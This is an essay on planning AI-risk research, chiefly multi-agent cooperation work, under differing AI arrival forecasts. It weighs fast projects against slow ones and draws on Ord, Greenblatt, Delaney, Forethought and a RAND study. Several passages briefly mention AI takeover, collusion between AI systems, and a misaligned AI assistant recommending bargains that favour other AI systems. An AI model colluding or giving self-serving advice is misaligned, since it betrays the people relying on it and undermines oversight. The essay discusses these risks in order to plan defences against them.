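Someone who doesn't know which forecast to believe should average the chances of being ready in time, not the factors in the last column. Suppose she gives equal weight to the researchers' forecast and to a version of the AI Futures Project's in which AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and, failing that, a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. The one-year project then has about a 75% chance of being ready in time, and the programme has a 57% chance. The programme therefore needs about 1.3 times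 the project's payoff, which is much closer to the 1.13 under the researchers' forecast than to the 2 under the earlier one. The earlier forecast has less influence because, if it is right, both options will often be too late.

The group could also change the programme to deliver half its value after one year. This would raise the programme's expected value by half under that version of the AI Futures Project's forecast, but by only about 6% under the researchers' forecast. If early delivery means giving up more than 6% of the programme's value, it is a net loss under the researchers' forecast but can still be worthwhile for someone who gives weight to both forecasts.

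The AI Futures Project's forecast also leaves out the pause that its authors want. A pause would give the five-year programme a much better chance of finishing, so slow research is worth more than the table suggests to someone who expects a pause.

### Fast and slow work on multi-agent risks

Research on multi-agent risks includes both kinds of project. The times below are rough estimates.

| Work | Time to first useful results | What takes the time |
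|---|---|---|
| Tests of deployed agents | Months | Little, since the agents exist and researchers have released tests that others can reuse |
| Incident reporting | One to two years | Agreeing on what to report, then collecting enough reports to show patterns |
| Interaction standards, such as permanent identifiers for agents | Two to five years | Getting rival companies to agree on a standard and adopt it |
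| Bargaining theory | About five years | Turning general results into something developers can use |
| Training researchers | Four to ten years | Completing a doctorate, then doing independent work |

Experience lends some support to the estimate for theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk published its agenda on cooperation in January 2020, and in 2025 it began drafting proposals for how AI companies could use one of the agenda's main ideas. Researchers developed tests faster. The Cooperative AI Foundation called for them in a February 2025 report, and by 2026 researchers could test groups of up to 256 agents.

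Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, a group should put most of its effort into the work in the first two rows. A company that replaced its human researchers in 2027 would presumably have large numbers of AI agents working together, so tests of how agents behave in groups would be useful almost immediately. Under the other three forecasts, a five-year delay reduces the expected value by at most a fifth, so the choice depends mainly on which work is best.

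Fast work goes out of date. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the world will be different by then. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035 a collapse in AI investment might have ruined today's leading companies, and China might have overtaken the United States in making chips. A standard negotiated by today's companies might not suit their successors, and testing the agents of 2027 would teach researchers little about the agents of 2035. Ord concludes that people who take late dates seriously should be less keen on plans that depend on the details of the present.

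Theory and trained researchers should stay useful longer, though theory can also become outdated if it assumes the wrong kind of AI. A group can reduce that risk by doing the fast work first and using the results to choose theoretical questions. For example, if tests showed that agents fail to cooperate mostly because they misjudge each other's intentions, theorists could concentrate on private information.

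### Reasons to concentrate on early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with Ord that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates. But in a comment on *Broad Timelines*, he argued that most people should focus on early dates. He gave a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. If full automation is the deadline, a five-year programme has about an even chance of finishing in time, so it would need up to twice the benefit of a one-year project to be equally worthwhile.

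One of his reasons is that few people work on these problems now. Ord agrees, and thinks that in some cases this matters more than the chance of being too late. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the growth of the effective altruism movement at 10–25% a year. The movement supplies many of the people who work on AI risk. A field that grows by 20% a year becomes two and a half times as large in five years. If an extra researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field, someone who starts in five years will contribute only 40% as much as someone who starts now. This 60% loss is three times what Ord takes off for a late book.

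However, this argument favours working now, not choosing projects that finish quickly. A theorist who starts a five-year programme today does much of the work while the field is still small. The argument is strongest against training new researchers, who will start their careers in a more crowded field.

Greenblatt also thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous, and Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, explains how this can change a plan. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 2.5% if it doesn't. The early case then accounts for 6 of the 8 percentage points of total risk, although it is only a quarter as likely as the late one. Someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe should give the early case most of their attention. But Delaney adds that someone who thinks an early arrival almost certainly ends badly may do more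 good by preparing for a late one, where success is possible.

Forethought replies that the benefit of preventing a takeover by AI also depends on how well everything else goes. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four further probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that the world avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that these people avoid locking in mistaken values and strike good bargains with others. For an arrival by 2027, Taylor's estimates were, in that order, 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 21%. For 2035 they were 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to 27%. By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 1.3 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. MacAskill's estimates gave a ratio of about 1.5. Taylor and MacAskill call many of these figures guesses and say that estimates made on another day might have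 favoured 2027, so the method is more useful than the result.

Much research on cooperation improves the future only if AI does not take over, and Forethought treats such work as a separate category. Its list of what could still go wrong without a takeover includes threats and failure to make deals that benefit everyone, both of which bargaining theory studies. Because Forethought expects takeover to be less likely the later AI arrives, it tentatively advises people doing this work to plan for arrival more than ten years away. Tests for collusion between AI systems, by contrast, could help prevent a takeover and are most valuable early.

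Greenblatt's last main reason is that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while the reverse is less often true. Delaney similarly argues that a group that prepared for an early arrival has time to make a new plan if AI turns out to be far away, but a group that prepared for a late one may have no time to adjust if AI comes early. This argument is strong for incident reporting, which is useful whenever AI arrives, and weaker for tests that go out of date. It does not apply to work such as training people, which nobody can fit into the final year.

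Delaney tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast instead of the median. Ana, the invented forecaster whose median for HLMI is 2040, would then plan for 2033, and someone using the researchers' forecast would plan for about 2037. A programme that ends in 2031 would finish before both dates, so even a planner who leans towards early dates need not reject it.

Research that produces results quickly is also attractive because serious harm may come well before HLMI, as Clifton and the Cooperative AI Foundation's report both argued. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on national strategy, expects that damaging incidents may become permanent as more autonomous agents enter complex systems. If so, the benefit a country gets from AI depends partly on how much it loses to accidents, misuse and failures that spread. A programme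 that produces results in 2031 can't help with incidents in 2028, whenever HLMI arrives. Incident reporting could help with those earlier incidents and give later researchers better data.

### Leaving the research to future AI

If AI will soon be able to do research on cooperation, people could save their money and let it do the work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for 2025 included using AI research assistants. Forethought makes a financial case for waiting, because good people are scarce and slow to hire, but once an AI can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford. Forethought therefore thinks funders can often do more good by planning for advanced AI to arrive around 2035 than by 2027.

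This strategy depends on a long enough gap between the first capable AI research assistants and the deadline. Suppose assistants that work ten times as fast as people become available in January 2030. They could redo three years of human theory in less than four months. If the deadline is in 2035, those months hardly matter, and the human theorists could have spent 2027 to 2029 on something else. If the deadline is in mid-2030, the assistants have only six months, and the earlier human work saves them most of that time. Forethought accepts that if AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, there will be little time to use such assistants before superintelligence.

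The assistants also have to be trustworthy. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. Relying on a misaligned AI for advice about bargaining would be similarly dangerous, because an AI with its own goals could recommend agreements that favour other AI systems.

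Checking the advice will be easier in some areas than others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check. Its author expects the most progress on projects that also take few resources to check and need few new ideas. Simulations of agents and proofs in bargaining theory partly fit that description, and AI has already solved open problems in mathematics. But a computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions without showing that real AI agents satisfy them. Researchers need behavioral data to test that, and they can collect it only while the agents are in use.

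A group starting now could leave most of the proofs and programming to AI and have its people choose the questions, collect the data and judge the results. It should not wait for AI to negotiate standards between rival companies, because the companies themselves have to agree. AI also cannot quickly give young researchers several years of experience.

### Unequal costs and triggers for reassessment

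In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues compare the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe and obvious. If governments prepare in the 2020s and it arrives in 2050, they will have paid early for expertise and testing that are useful anyway. This seems to favour preparing for an early date, but Sarma and colleagues warn that anyone can use a small chance of catastrophe to justify almost any expense. Hasty rules could also protect large companies from new competitors and discourage useful research, preventing inventions that nobody can count.

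They recommend giving priority to measures that help on any date, such as technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. They then match other measures to the evidence that should prompt them:

- **Security:** governments should respond to what AI demonstrably can do, before companies release it, and assume the earlier of the plausible dates.
- **Research and training:** support should continue at a steady rate whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
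- **Help for displaced workers:** this can follow measured effects on jobs, but governments need to build the system beforehand.

Tests of AI agents fit the first category, and training researchers fits the second. Incident reporting is most like the third, since it responds to harm after it happens but works only if someone has set it up beforehand.

Sarma and colleagues look for strategies that do reasonably well in many possible futures, whereas Ord wants to maximise expected impact. In his July interview, Ord called minimising regret a common mistake. Suppose a fast project yields 10 whether AI arrives early or late, while a slow one yields nothing if AI is early and 18 if it is late. At worst, the fast project yields 8 less than the other, and the slow one yields 10 less. A planner who minimises the largest possible regret will therefore choose the fast project. But if early arrival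 has a 25% chance, the slow project yields 13.5 on average. Ord's approach gives the better result if the probabilities are roughly right. But the slow project is better only if the chance of early arrival is below 44%, and the AI Futures Project's range for 2027 alone extends from below that to well above it.

The RAND study also recommends that governments set concrete triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI that completes software projects of several weeks without help, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Redwood Research's findings suggest that AI has already reached the first, at least for projects that are easy to check. It has probably not reached the second, since even Anthropic's estimate for August was 26%.

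Yet the study's chapter on strategy warns against treating such indicators as automatic triggers for a response, because experts often dispute what a result means and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The two pieces of advice are compatible if crossing a threshold commits planners only to reconsider their plans, but the risk is that they will do so and then take no action. Sarma and colleagues themselves observe that AI has passed many remarkable milestones, none of which caused a dramatic change in policy.

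Language models drafted most of the RAND study, while its human authors directed, checked and revised the text. Some of its statements should be read with care. The strategy chapter states that the range of forecasts has narrowed, but the previous chapter describes a range from months to decades. The advice about triggers does not depend on that claim.

The group with the five-year programme could adapt this advice by reviewing its plan every six months, since Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s. It could also commit to an extra review whenever an indicator crosses its threshold. If AI were leading more than half of a top company's research by mid-2027, the group might publish its unfinished results and move its theorists to testing. If the share had stalled at around a quarter, the group would have good reason to continue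 with its plan.
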